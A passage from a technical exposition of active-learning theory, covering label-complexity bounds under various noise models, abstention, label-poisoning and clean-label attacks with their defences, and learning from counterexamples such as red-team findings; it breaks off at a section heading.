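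This does not prove that active learning fails for neural networks. The version space includes every setting of the parameters that fits the labels, however contrived, but training reaches some settings more often than others. If the networks it usually reaches tend to give similar answers on similar inputs, a label on one photograph is evidence about others like it. To prove that active learning saves labels, a theorist has to state such a tendency as an assumption about the task or the model.

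### Smooth targets and networks that can abstain

Zhu and Nowak assume that the probability of a "yes" label varies smoothly with the input and is close to one half for few inputs. They choose a network architecture just large enough to approximate any such function to the required accuracy. Their algorithm, NeuralCAL, requests labels for inputs where the remaining networks' predictions differ, and discards a network only if its errors clearly exceed those of the best one.

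Let D be the number of input features, α the number of derivatives that the smoothness assumption bounds, and β a measure of how rare ambiguous inputs are. Up to logarithmic factors, passive learning needs ε^(−(D+2α+αβ)/(α+αβ)) labels, and NeuralCAL needs θ·ε^(−(D+2α)/(α+αβ)). With D = 10, α = 2 and β = 1, the exponents are −4 and −3.5. For ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, passive learning needs 100 million labels and NeuralCAL needs θ times 10 million. In this example θ can range from 1 to 10, so the saving ranges from tenfold to nothing.

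Zhu and Nowak identify some conditions that keep θ small enough for active learning to save labels, such as inputs that come from a countable set of points, but they don't have a general bound for neural networks. In *Interactive Machine Learning*, Zhu also leaves a full analysis to future work.

Zhu and Nowak get a much better dependence on ε by letting the network abstain. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, and an abstention has a loss of 1/2 − γ, slightly less than the expected loss of a random guess. With γ = 0.01, the loss for abstaining is 0.49. The learner then doesn't have to request labels for inputs that are almost equally likely to be "yes" or "no". The number of labels grows only as a power of log(1/ε), without any assumption that ambiguous inputs are rare. But it can also grow as 1/γ raised to a power that increases with the number of features. They prove that no active learner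 can avoid this, even if a single ReLU unit determines the label probabilities. For images or text, which have thousands of features, the guarantee is therefore too weak to predict a useful saving.

### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies an input by comparing one feature at a time with a cut-off until it reaches a leaf that contains the answer. Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, give the first explicit bound on θ for this class. They show that if no path through the tree tests the same feature twice and the n data points fill a regular grid, θ is at most on the order of (ln n)ʰ for trees of height h.

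Without either assumption, the tree can again isolate small groups of inputs. Suppose a million points fill a 100 × 100 × 100 grid. A path that tests the first feature twice can require it to be at least 37 and then at most 37, which isolates a slice containing 1% of the points. The 100 possible slices cover the whole grid, so θ is at least 100. In general, with n points and D features, θ grows at least as fast as n^(1/D).

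If all the points lie on a diagonal line instead of filling the grid, limiting the tree to one test per feature doesn't help. Point i has value i for every feature, so a tree can isolate it by checking that the first feature is at least i and the second is at most i. The problem is then the same as searching for a one-point interval, and θ is as large as n.

When both assumptions hold, the algorithm from Soltani Moakhar and colleagues finds a tree whose error is at most 1 + ε times that of the best tree. The number of labels it needs grows as a power of ln n, but the power is large. For trees of height 2, one term contains (ln n)⁶, which is about 7 million when n is a million. Ignoring constants, that factor alone is larger than the dataset until n reaches about 24 million, so the result doesn't guarantee a saving on datasets of ordinary size.

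More informative labels can also help. In *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions*, Black, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) study data divided among k boxes in D dimensions, each with its own label. Once several points are known to share a label, every other point inside the smallest box around them must have that label, so CAL can skip it. They prove that CAL needs at most 4kD·log(1 + n/(kD)) labels on average to classify all n points, and that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. With a million points, four boxes and ten features, the bound is below 2,400 labels.

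For decision trees with a fixed number of leaves, each with its own label, the count falls further, to the order of D + log n. But trees with only "yes" and "no" leaves can still need on the order of n labels. In the interval problem, for example, a "no" doesn't show which side the interval is on. If annotators could instead answer "too far left", "inside" or "too far right", the learner could find one position among 1,000 with about ten labels.

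### Savings for one fixed target

The lower bounds so far assume the correct model that is hardest to learn for each target error. The results are more favourable to active learning if the correct model and the distribution stay fixed while the number of labels grows. Hanneke (2012) proved in *Activized Learning* that, in the realizable setting, any passive algorithm for a class of finite VC dimension can be turned into an active one that needs fewer labels. The ratio of active to passive label counts approaches zero as the target error ε shrinks, except for correct models and distributions that are already easy for the passive algorithm.

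For intervals, the active learner first requests labels at random. If it finds a "yes", it can locate both ends of the interval by binary search. If it doesn't, it outputs "no" everywhere. Let w be the probability that a random input falls inside the interval, and let P be the number of labels the passive algorithm needs for an error of ε. Hanneke shows that the active learner needs at most the larger of 8 + 4·log₂ P and (2/w)·ln(1/ε) labels for an expected error of 2ε. If the interval contains 10% of inputs, about 140 labels are enough for ε = 0.001 and about 280 for ε = 0.000001. If it contains 0.1% of inputs, the bound for ε = 0.000001 rises to about 27,600 labels, still far below the million or so that passive learning needs.

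This is consistent with the worst-case bound of 1/ε, because the expected error for each interval eventually falls exponentially with the number of labels n spent on the random search, while the worst expected error over all intervals falls only as 1/n. The search misses the interval with probability (1 − w)ⁿ, and the learner's error is then w, so its expected error is about w(1 − w)ⁿ, ignoring the small error left after the binary search. For an interval with w = 1%, this is 4 in 10 million after 1,000 labels and 2 in 100 billion after 2,000. But the hardest interval for a given n has w = 1/(n + 1), and its expected error is about 1/(e·n), where e is about 2.72. This is 0.037% after 1,000 labels and only halves after 2,000.

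Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Rates for Active Learning*, work out the best possible rates for fixed targets in the realizable setting. They find four cases. The table compares some of their examples by how the error falls with the number of labels, n:

| Model class | Active, worst case | Active, fixed target | Passive, fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on the integers | Exponentially | As fast as desired | Exponentially |
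| Thresholds on the real line | Exponentially | Exponentially | As 1/n |
| Intervals on the real line | As 1/n | Exponentially | As 1/n |
| Linear classifiers in two or more dimensions | As 1/n | Faster than 1/n, but sometimes only barely | As 1/n |
| All possible classifiers | No guarantee | Can be arbitrarily slow | Can be arbitrarily slow |

Choosing labels works well for intervals when the target is fixed, because one "yes" label leaves two threshold problems, which together have a star number of 4. With linear classifiers, large star sets can remain no matter how many labels the learner has. For the class of all classifiers, choosing labels does not improve the rate, which matches the earlier argument about classes that can fit anything.

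These results are less useful to a developer who has to decide when to stop labelling, because w is unknown. If the correct model answers "no" everywhere, the interval learner has zero error from the start, but the developer can't rule out that it has missed a short interval. Hanneke reports a 2010 result by Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan that, in this case, finding a good model and confirming that it is good takes essentially as many labels as passive learning.

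### Labels for inputs the learner composes

The circle of 1,000 points is hard partly because the learner can only request labels for those points. If it can ask about any location on the plane, it needs far fewer labels. The learner can draw a square around the circle and request the labels of its four corners. If they all match, every point inside the square has the same label. If they differ, the correct line crosses two sides of the square, and the learner can tell which two from the corner labels. A binary search using twenty labels on each of these sides then locates each crossing to within about a millionth of the side length. At most two of the 1,000 points are still in doubt, so the learner needs at most 46 labels in total.

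This method can fail if many points lie close to the line. Wang and Dughmi prove that for linear classifiers in two dimensions, the number of labels needed still grows only as log(1/ε), whatever the distribution. Their learner divides the remaining points into four quadrants, each with a fixed share of the points. It then constructs a constant number of inputs whose labels determine those of a constant fraction of the points, and repeats. This relies on linear classifiers giving the same label to every point in a region enclosed by points with that label.

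Composing inputs brings no such gain for intervals. A "no" at a new location is as uninformative as a "no" at a point in the pool, so the learner still needs on the order of 1/ε labels. The star number is infinite for both intervals and linear classifiers, so it doesn't determine which classes are easy when the learner can compose inputs. Wang and Dughmi conjecture that, for infinite classes, logarithmic growth is possible exactly when a constant number of composed inputs can always halve the remaining labellings of a pool.

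In some settings, learning is possible only if the learner can ask about inputs it composes itself. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, return to the model in Valiant's 1984 paper, in which the learner sees only random "yes" examples and must never label a "no" input "yes". Under these rules, linear classifiers in two or more dimensions cannot be learned from examples alone. They can be learned if the learner can also ask about inputs it composes, and the number of questions grows only as a power of log(1/ε).

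People may be unable to label composed inputs, an objection that Wang and Dughmi trace to Angluin's 1988 paper and to a 1992 paper by Eric Baum and Kenneth Lang, *Query learning can work poorly when a human oracle is used*. Binary search makes the problem worse. Searching between a picture of a 3 and a picture of an 8 would require labels for blends that are neither digit, and the annotator's answer would be close to a guess. A pool of real pictures also contains ambiguous cases, but those are at least inputs the model might receive in use.

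The objection matters less when the labels come from a laboratory experiment or a computer simulation, both of which Hanneke lists as possible sources. A neural network can also supply labels, since it returns an output for any input. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) presents an algorithm that uses chosen queries to recover all the parameters of certain deep networks, in polynomial time for a fixed depth. The networks must use polynomial functions and have outputs that are convex in the inputs. The number of queries is roughly the number of input features raised to the square of the depth, so even under these restrictions the method is practical only for very shallow networks.

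## How wrong labels limit the saving

CAL deletes a candidate model as soon as one label contradicts it. If that label is wrong, CAL deletes the correct model and can't get it back. In the threshold example, CAL requests about 16 labels to reach an error of 0.1%. If the annotator is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that all 16 labels are correct is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. In the other 81% of runs, at least one wrong label removes the true cut-off at 0.5.

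After a false "no" at 0.55, CAL can't recover by seeing more examples, because it keeps only cut-offs above 0.55. These all label inputs below 0.55 "no", so CAL never requests another label there, and its final model mislabels at least the 5% of inputs between 0.5 and 0.55. A passive learner would keep receiving labels from that range, and nine in ten of them would contradict the false one.

If annotators make mistakes independently, the learner can reduce errors by asking several of them each question and taking the majority answer. When each annotator is wrong 10% of the time, the majority of nine is wrong only about once in 1,100 questions. Sixteen questions then require 144 labels, still far fewer than the 3,700 a passive learner needs when every label is correct.

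Repeating labels doesn't help if all the annotators share a misconception. It also takes many more annotators when opinion is almost evenly split. If 51% would answer "yes" and 49% "no", a majority vote needs about 24,000 annotators to be as reliable as the nine above.

### Deleting only clearly worse models

Maria-Florina Balcan, Alina Beygelzimer and John Langford published the A² algorithm ("agnostic active") in 2006. Hanneke calls it the first real progress on active learning in the agnostic setting. Like CAL, it keeps a set of candidates and requests labels where they disagree, but it needs much stronger evidence to delete one:

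1. Draw random inputs from the disagreement region and request their labels.
2. For each candidate, count its mistakes on these labels and calculate an upper and a lower confidence bound on its error rate in the region.
3. Delete a candidate only if its lower bound is above some other candidate's upper bound.
4. Work out the new, smaller disagreement region and repeat until the remaining candidates are within ε of each other.

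Suppose three candidates get 25%, 30% and 40% of 400 labels wrong, and each figure has a margin of five percentage points. A² deletes the candidate at 40%, because its lower bound of 35% is above the best candidate's upper bound of 30%. The candidate at 30% stays, because its lower bound of 25% is below that upper bound. A² uses wider margins than these in practice, because they must hold for every candidate at once.

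A² never needs labels from outside the disagreement region, because the remaining candidates all give the same answers there. They therefore make the same mistakes, which cancel out when any of them are compared.

With noise, the region stops shrinking. Two models that each have an error of 5% can disagree on up to 10% of inputs, because they can be wrong on different ones. In general, a candidate whose error is within ε of the best error ν can differ from the best model on up to a fraction 2ν + ε of inputs. By the definition of the disagreement coefficient θ, the region can then have a probability of up to θ(2ν + ε). When ε is much smaller than ν, this bound is on the order of θν, and further labels don't reduce it.

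This gives the older upper bound on the number of labels. A passive learner needs on the order of dν/ε² labelled examples. An active learner can draw the same number of examples but request labels only for those in the region of disagreement, a fraction of about θν, so it needs on the order of θ·dν²/ε² labels. The first general analysis of A² had θ² in place of θ. In 2007, Sanjoy Dasgupta, Daniel Hsu and Claire Monteleoni proposed a method that reduced this to θ, and Hanneke credits it with setting a new standard of simplicity.

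For each new input, the method trains two models, one that must label it "yes" and one that must label it "no". If one model makes many more mistakes on the earlier data, the method infers the other's label. If the difference could be due to chance, it requests the label. CAL uses a similar test, but checks whether each model can fit the data perfectly, which noise makes impossible.

*Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) drops the set of candidates, so an unlucky sample can't permanently delete the best model. It requests labels at random and weights them as Active Cover does. The weighted sample gives an unbiased estimate of any model's error, even if the model is outside the class the learner used. So a developer who later switches to a different type of model can reuse the labels.

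### Labels that are nearly coin flips

In the worst case, any active learner needs at least a constant times dν²/ε² labels. Matti Kääriäinen proved the ν²/ε² part in 2006, and later work added the factor d.

The difficult case is a set of d inputs whose labels are close to coin flips and whose total probability is about 2ν. Even the best model is wrong nearly half the time on these inputs, so its overall error is about ν. Each input's labels lean slightly towards "yes" or "no", and the learner must find out which. For wrong guesses to raise the error by ε, the lean must be on the order of ε/ν, and detecting that lean takes on the order of (ν/ε)² labels for each input.

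With d = 100, ν = 5% and ε = 1%, the learner needs 25 labels for each of 100 inputs, or 2,500 in total, ignoring constants. It needs these repeated labels even if it knows exactly which inputs are difficult.

A passive learner needs those labels too, but only about 10% of its random examples fall on the difficult inputs. It therefore needs on the order of 1/ν times as many labels, which is why the passive baseline is dν/ε².

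For the same d, ν and ε, the leading terms are 50,000 labels for passive learning, at least 2,500 for active learning, and 2,500 × θ under the older upper bound. The older bound implies a tenfold saving when θ = 2, as for thresholds, a twofold saving when θ = 10, and no saving when θ is above 20. For intervals, θ can be as large as 1/ε, or 100 here, and the bound gives 250,000 labels, five times the passive figure. An active learner never needs that many, since it can always request labels at random, as Hanneke and Yang note. But the bound did not settle whether classes with a large θ could benefit from active learning at all.

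### A saving for every model class

*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) shows that, for every model class, an active learner can multiply the leading term of the passive label count by a factor proportional to ν. The disagreement coefficient θ does not appear in the resulting term, so the count in the example falls from 50,000 to 2,500 however large θ is. The lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve this term by more than a constant factor.

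When many candidates each differ from the best model on a different small set of inputs, A² requests labels on all of those sets. Yet each candidate is easy to compare with the best model, because the two give the same answer on almost every input and their error rates can't differ much by chance. Comparisons need many labels when two candidates have nearly the same error but disagree often.

Hanneke's algorithm finds the inputs that cause this difficulty and treats them separately. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) describes this approach as adaptively isolating "variance regions" and uses a similar one for passive learning. The paper's algorithm searches for two nearly optimal candidates that disagree on many inputs, moves those inputs into a separate region, and repeats the search on the rest. Along the way, it discards candidates that are clearly worse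 than the best.

A simplified case shows why the separate region stays small. On any input where two candidates disagree, one of them must be wrong. If one of the two is the best model and they have almost the same error, the best model is wrong on about half of the inputs where they disagree. Since its total error is ν, such comparisons can move inputs with a total probability of at most about 2ν into the separate region. With ν = 5%, that is at most about 10% of inputs, whatever the value of θ. The learner needs a dense sample of labels in that region but a much sparser one elsewhere. The full proof is harder because the learner doesn't know which candidate is best, so it may compare two others.

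The word "always" in Hanneke's title refers to the leading term, which dominates only when ε is small compared with ν. With correct labels, ν is zero and the term vanishes, but the learner still has to find rare "yes" inputs. For example, the class of models that answer "yes" on at most 100 inputs has d = 100. If 100 inputs in a pool of 5,000 equally likely ones are "yes", answering "no" everywhere gives an error of 2%. To reduce it to 1%, the learner must find half of the "yes" inputs, and "no" labels give almost no information about where they are. It therefore has to label about half the pool, or 2,500 inputs, which is as many labels as the whole leading term in the noisy example.

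The result also does not restore an exponential saving. If ε falls from 1% to 0.1% while ν stays at 5%, the leading term rises from 50,000 labels to 5 million for passive learning and from 2,500 to 250,000 for active learning. Active learning needs a twentieth of the labels in both cases.

The saving is smaller when labels are noisier. If even the best reward model (a model trained on human comparisons to score responses) contradicted 30% of people's choices between chatbot replies, the two leading terms would differ by a factor of only about three, and the constants could cancel that difference. Searching a large class for pairs of nearly optimal candidates is also computationally difficult, so the theorem doesn't provide a practical algorithm for neural networks.

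### When most labels are reliable

In the worst case, the noise falls where it does the most harm. Let η(x) be the probability that an annotator labels input x "yes". The two most common milder conditions that theorists study limit how often η(x) is close to one half. Both assume that the model class contains the best possible classifier, which gives the more likely answer on every input.

Under Massart noise, also called bounded noise, η(x) differs from one half by at least γ for every input. With γ = 0.4, each label has at most a 10% chance of being wrong. Passive learning needs on the order of d/(γε) labels. If the star number s is finite, active learning needs at most on the order of s/γ² labels, up to logarithmic factors.

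The number of labels therefore still grows only logarithmically as the target error falls, but noise affects active learning more than passive learning. Let β be the highest probability that a label is wrong. Hanneke and Yang show that active learning needs fewer labels than passive learning, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the star number s is much smaller than (1 − 2β)d/ε. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1%, this limit is 8,000 when β is 10% and 200 when β is 49%. A class with a star number of 200 is well below the limit when β is 10%, but has no guaranteed saving when β is 49%.

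The difference arises because wrong answers add little to the error when an input's labels are almost evenly split. If an input gets the label "yes" 51% of the time, a model that answers "no" is wrong only two percentage points more often than one that answers "yes". A passive learner can therefore leave more of these inputs unresolved. An active learner gains less from doing so, because it needs few extra labels to resolve a few more inputs.

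Massart noise excludes some very ordinary problems. In logistic regression, η(x) moves gradually from 0 to 1 as a score rises, and it passes through one half where the score is zero. Any input with a score of exactly zero violates the condition. Tsybakov noise allows such inputs as long as they are rare. It requires that, for every t > 0,

P(|η(x) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ c·t^(α/(1−α))

where c is a constant and α is between 0 and 1. A larger α means fewer ambiguous inputs. If scores are spread evenly around zero in the logistic example, the probability of being within t of a coin flip is roughly proportional to t, so α is 1/2.

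Hanneke and colleagues proved that the optimal label count for passive learning is on the order of d/ε^(2−α), plus a term for the required confidence, which closed a twenty-year-old logarithmic gap between the upper and lower bounds. For active learning, Hanneke and Yang give a count of about d/ε^(2−2α) for every class of VC dimension d when α is at most 1/2. With α = 1/2, d = 100 and ε = 1%, the formulas give 100,000 labels for passive learning and 10,000 for active learning. At ε = 0.01%, they give 100 million and 1 million. The advantage of active learning grows from tenfold to a hundredfold as ε shrinks, whereas it stays fixed in the agnostic setting with constant ν.

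The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors of d and 1/δ, and lower-order terms:

| Type of noise | Passive learning | Active learning |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong labels, finite s | d/ε | s·log(1/ε) |
| Massart, finite s | d/(γε) | s·log(1/ε)/γ² |
| Tsybakov, α at most 1/2 | d/ε^(2−α) | d/ε^(2−2α) |
| Agnostic, best error ν | dν/ε² | dν²/ε² |

When α is above 1/2, the number of labels active learning needs depends on the star number again. If the star number is infinite, the label count grows about as fast as 1/ε in the worst case.

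### Permission to abstain

Active learners tend to request labels for the noisiest inputs. Suppose annotators agree on 90% of a chatbot's replies and split almost evenly on the rest. Once the model has learned the clear cases, its remaining uncertainty is about the other 10%, so it requests most of its labels for those replies. These labels are close to random, so the model stays uncertain and keeps requesting labels for the same replies.

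The learner can avoid this if it is allowed to answer "don't know". The usual score is Chow's error, which Zhu and Nowak used for neural networks. It counts each abstention as 1/2 − γ of an error, where γ is a number the developer chooses, not a property of the noise.

A learner that estimates η(x) can then follow a simple rule:

- If the confidence interval for η(x) is entirely above or below one half, give the more likely answer.
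- If the interval contains one half but lies within γ of it, abstain.
- Otherwise, request a label.

If annotators label an input "yes" 50.1% of the time, the learner needs about 960,000 labels to show with 95% confidence that "yes" is the more likely answer, because the interval must extend less than 0.1 percentage points on each side. With γ = 0.05, the learner can instead abstain once the interval lies between 45% and 55%, which takes about 400 labels. This number depends on γ but not on the target error ε, so the hard case behind the dν²/ε² bound no longer applies.

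*Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) was the first paper to show that abstention can restore exponential savings in a general setting. Its algorithm must maintain the version space and test for disagreement, which nobody knows how to do efficiently for general classes. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) replaces these steps with ordinary regression, which estimates η(x), and keeps the exponential saving under Chow's error.

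The efficient method abstains only on inputs whose two possible labels are almost equally likely. If the application requires a definite answer, the developer can replace each abstention with a random guess, which adds little error. With γ = 0.05, a guess is wrong at most five percentage points more often than the best answer. If the model abstains on 20% of inputs, guessing adds at most one percentage point to its overall error.

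Sending abstentions to a person avoids even that problem, but may require as many labels as were saved in training. A model that abstained on 5% of a million daily requests would send 50,000 a day to reviewers. The reviewers would often disagree, since annotators were split on these cases.

### When someone supplies false labels on purpose

An attacker can put false labels on the inputs where they do the most damage. In 1988, Michael Kearns and Ming Li showed how little of this malicious noise a learner can tolerate. If each example comes from the attacker with probability β, then for any class with at least two suitably different models, no learner can guarantee an error below ε when β is ε/(1 + ε) or more. To guarantee an error below 1%, for example, β must be below about 0.99%.

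Two models are enough to prove this. Suppose they disagree on only one input, which occurs with probability ε, and the adversary always sends that input with a false label. Correctly labelled copies of the input make up (1 − β)ε of the examples, and falsely labelled copies make up β. These shares are equal when β = ε/(1 + ε). The input then gets "yes" and "no" equally often, whichever model is correct, so it is impossible to tell from any number of labels which one is.

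An active learner uses fewer labels, so a fixed number of hostile ones makes up a larger share. Fifty hostile labels are 0.1% of the 50,000 random labels in the earlier example, well below the 0.99% limit, but they are 2% of 2,500 chosen labels.

A larger share of false labels doesn't always do more damage. The Kearns–Li limit applies to examples drawn from the whole distribution, but the chosen examples may all come from a region that contains 5% of inputs. One false label among 2,500 chosen ones then changes a candidate's estimated overall error by 5%/2,500, or 0.002 percentage points, the same as one false label among 50,000 random ones.

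Wrong labels are a bigger risk early on. If a learner starts with 100 labels from across the distribution and 50 are hostile, it may discard the best model in the first round. Binary search is even more fragile, since one wrong answer to its first question eliminates the half of the line that contains the true cut-off.

The share of hostile labels also depends on how the attacker supplies them. If dishonest annotators give one in every thousand answers, 2,500 labels will contain only two or three hostile ones, and the share stays at 0.1%. With fewer labels, the share rises if the attacker has a fixed number of answers to give or can get the learner to pick particular examples. Fifty planted examples are 0.1% of a pool of 50,000, but if they are designed to make the learner uncertain, it may select all of them among its 2,500.

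### What protection costs in labels

A developer can use part of the saving to collect repeated labels. Having three annotators label each of the 2,500 chosen examples would require 7,500 labels, still less than a sixth of the passive total. If 50 of those labels are hostile and the developer assigns annotators at random, the attacker would get a majority on only a third of one example on average. An attacker who can choose which examples to label could get a majority on 25, or 1% of them. Three labels are also too few to settle examples on which honest annotators are almost evenly split.

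Voting among models guarantees a limit on errors even if the attacker can plant whole examples. To withstand 50 hostile examples, the developer can split the data at random into 201 groups, train a model on each, and let the models vote. At most 50 groups contain a hostile example, so for the vote to be wrong, at least 51 of the 151 models trained on clean groups must also be wrong. The vote can therefore be wrong on at most about three times as many inputs as an average clean model.

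When learning a threshold from labels that are correct apart from the attacker's, binary search needs 12 labels in each group to reach an error of 0.1%, given enough unlabelled examples. The total is about 2,400 labels, compared with 12 when there is no attacker. Passive learning would need 3,700 labels in each group, or about 740,000 in total. Protecting against the attacker therefore multiplies the labels needed by about 200 for both methods and leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

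The same scheme fails for the noisy problem with d = 100. Splitting 2,500 chosen labels among 201 groups leaves about 12 per group, too few to train a model with a VC dimension of 100. Even 50,000 random labels would provide only about 250 per group. In both cases the developer would have to buy many more labels.

### Correct labels on planted examples

An attacker can do harm without any false labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds correctly labelled examples whose inputs will mislead the learner. Rechecking the labels doesn't help, because they are correct.

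Such an attack can make CAL waste labels. Suppose the remaining cut-offs lie between 0.42 and 0.57, and the attacker submits inputs at 0.4201, 0.4202, 0.4203 and so on. Each falls inside the disagreement region, so CAL requests its label, receives a correct "no", and moves the lower limit up by only 0.0001. The attacker can repeat this about 800 times before reaching the true cut-off at 0.5, while the whole task should take about 16 labels. Binary search is much less affected because it queries the middle of the range each time. Adding 800 inputs to a pool of 3,700 raises the number of labels it needs from 12 to 13.

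A clean-label attack can also cause errors on particular inputs. Suppose a learner puts its cut-off halfway between the highest "no" example, at 0.49, and the lowest "yes" example, at 0.52. The cut-off is then 0.505, and an input at 0.497 correctly gets "no". If the attacker adds a correctly labelled "yes" at 0.501, the cut-off moves to 0.4955 and the same input wrongly gets "yes".

Without noise, correct labels never eliminate the correct model, so a learner that fits all its labels can be misled only in the disagreement region of its genuine examples. That region is small for thresholds but can be large for linear classifiers in many dimensions. Avrim Blum, Steve Hanneke, Jian Qian and Han Shao proved in *Robust Learning under Clean-Label Attack* (2021) that linear classifiers can require a number of examples exponential in the dimension even when there is a gap between the two kinds of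 input, and that no number is enough when there is no gap. If the attacker can add at most t examples, the number needed for a general class of finite VC dimension grows almost in proportion to t, much as in the voting scheme.

Abstention is a defence that needs fewer labels. A learner that answers only when all the remaining candidates agree never makes a mistake in this setting, however many correctly labelled examples the attacker adds. Planted examples can only shrink the disagreement region, so they don't make the learner abstain more often on genuine inputs. In the threshold problem, it abstains on about 16 of the first 3,700 genuine inputs, the same number for which CAL requests labels. If it requests labels only when it abstains, 50 planted inputs can add at most 50 labels to those 16.

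This rule works poorly for intervals and other classes with a large disagreement coefficient, because the learner would abstain on too many genuine inputs. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) adapts an idea from Hanneke's work on making passive algorithms active. The learner checks whether the remaining candidates can label sets of k inputs in every possible way, rather than only whether two candidates disagree about one input. For a short interval among many "no" inputs, the candidates may disagree about almost every input but be unable to label most pairs in all four ways, so the learner can still answer. The guarantee against mistakes is harder to extend to noisy labels, because one honest error can eliminate the correct model, as in CAL.

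## Learning from counterexamples to the current model

An attacker plants examples to mislead a learner. A red team also supplies examples of its own choosing, but it looks for inputs that the current model gets wrong, so that training can correct them. The standard mathematical model of this exchange is the equivalence query from Angluin's 1988 paper. Learning proceeds in rounds:

1. The learner proposes a model.
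2. A searcher compares the proposal with the correct model. If they agree on every input, the searcher accepts it and learning ends.
3. If they don't, the searcher returns a counterexample, an input that the proposed model gets wrong.
4. The learner revises its model and proposes again.

In Angluin's poker example, the learner has to work out when one hand beats another. Suppose it proposes that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. The searcher could return a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, which the rule wrongly counts as a win. It could also return a queen-high hand with no pair against a jack-high hand, a win the rule misses.

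*Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) applies the equivalence-query model to deployed systems. Users of a language model flag bad replies, and the developer later releases a revised version. In this setting, the searcher may accept a model once it is good enough, even if it is not exactly right.

The theory counts rounds, and each round before the last uses one counterexample. It doesn't count the effort of finding one.

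### What the location of a mistake reveals

When there are only two possible answers, the correct label of a counterexample is always the opposite of the model's answer, so the new information is which input the searcher returned.

For example, suppose the learner proposes a threshold of 0.3 and the searcher returns 0.47. The model labels this input "yes", so the correct label is "no" and the correct threshold is above 0.47. If the learner had instead requested a label for an input just above 0.3, the answer "no" would have shown only that the threshold is above 0.3.

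A single counterexample can replace many labels. In the earlier search for a one-point interval among 1,000 inputs, each candidate model answers "yes" on only one input. If the learner proposes a model that answers "no" everywhere, the only possible counterexample is the one input where the correct model answers "yes", and that input identifies the correct model. A learner that requests labels one input at a time may need 999 labels.

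The learner gains even more if it knows how the searcher picks examples. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that requests a label and also receives the closest input with the opposite label. For a threshold, that input lies at the threshold, so the learner needs one request instead of about log(1/ε) ordinary labels. For a box in k dimensions with sides parallel to the axes, it needs two requests instead of about k·log(1/ε) ordinary labels.

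These gains depend on the rule the searcher follows. If the searcher may return any input with the opposite label within a distance set by the learner, learning a threshold again takes about log(1/ε) requests. A searcher with complete freedom could encode the correct model in its choice of example, so Mansouri and colleagues concentrate on natural rules, such as those based on distance.

Some software tools choose counterexamples by a known rule. For example, a program checker can return the smallest input on which a proposed program fails, and the learner can then discard every program that would have failed on a smaller input. Human red teams rarely follow such a rule, so the learner can safely conclude only that the model was wrong on the inputs they found.

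### Halving the candidates with each mistake

If the class is finite, the learner can propose the majority vote of the remaining candidates, as in Hegedűs's method for requesting labels, so that each counterexample eliminates at least half of them. This is the halving algorithm. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) states that it makes at most log₂|H| mistakes with |H| candidates, so at most 19 with a million candidates.

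The bound holds no matter how the searcher picks its examples, and it assumes nothing about the distribution of inputs. Littlestone's setting is online learning, in which the learner predicts one label at a time and finds out after each prediction whether it was right. Any online learner that makes at most M mistakes can also learn from equivalence queries with at most M + 1 proposals, because each counterexample is a mistake it would have made.

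The bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not when it makes them. Someone could show it the same familiar input a million times before showing it one it gets wrong.

Storing every candidate and taking a vote among them is usually impractical, and with many large networks each answer would take a lot of computation. The majority vote may also fall outside the model class. Braverman and colleagues give the example of learning a ranking from misordered pairs. If the remaining candidates are the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the majority puts A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is not a ranking. They therefore study learners that must propose a member of the class, just as a developer who updates a network's parameters keeps the same architecture.

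### The number of mistakes an adversary can force

The log₂|H| bound on mistakes can be far too high. For 1,000 singletons, hypotheses that each answer "yes" on exactly one input, the bound is almost 10, but the majority vote answers "no" everywhere and makes at most one mistake. The exact worst-case number of mistakes for the best possible learner is the Littlestone dimension, which Littlestone defines with a tree of inputs.

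An adversary starts with the input at the top of the tree and declares the learner's answer wrong. The correct answer leads down one of two branches to the next input, where the adversary does the same. The adversary may do this as long as some candidate fits all the answers it has given. The Littlestone dimension is the largest depth d of a tree in which every one of the 2ᵈ paths has a matching candidate.

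For each input, the best learner splits the remaining candidates into those that output "yes" and those that output "no", and predicts the output of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. If the remaining candidates have dimension d, the two groups can't both have dimension d, because joining their trees under this input would make a tree of depth d + 1. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension of the remaining candidates by at least one, so a learner that starts with candidates of dimension d makes at most d mistakes.

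The Littlestone dimension is never smaller than the VC dimension. Both require the class to contain a model for every pattern of answers, but the VC dimension uses one fixed set of inputs, while the Littlestone dimension uses a tree, in which the next input can depend on the earlier answers.

Thresholds show how large the gap can be. Littlestone considers thresholds on a row of 2ⁿ − 1 points. The VC dimension is 1, but the adversary can ask about the middle point, then the middle of whichever half remains, and so on. This forces n mistakes, or ten with 1,023 points. On a continuous line, there is always another point in the middle, so the number of mistakes is unlimited.

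The learner's model can still become accurate. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the learner always proposes the midpoint of the range of possible thresholds, every counterexample removes at least half of that range. After ten counterexamples, the range is narrower than 0.001, so the error is below 0.1%. The adversary can keep finding mistakes forever, but they affect a shrinking share of inputs. By itself, a red team's ability to find one more failure is weak evidence that a model performs badly in ordinary use.

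The learner has to choose its proposals well to get this benefit. If it moves its threshold only just past each counterexample, a hostile searcher can return 0.3001, then 0.3002, then 0.3003, and the error hardly changes.

### Hostile and random searchers

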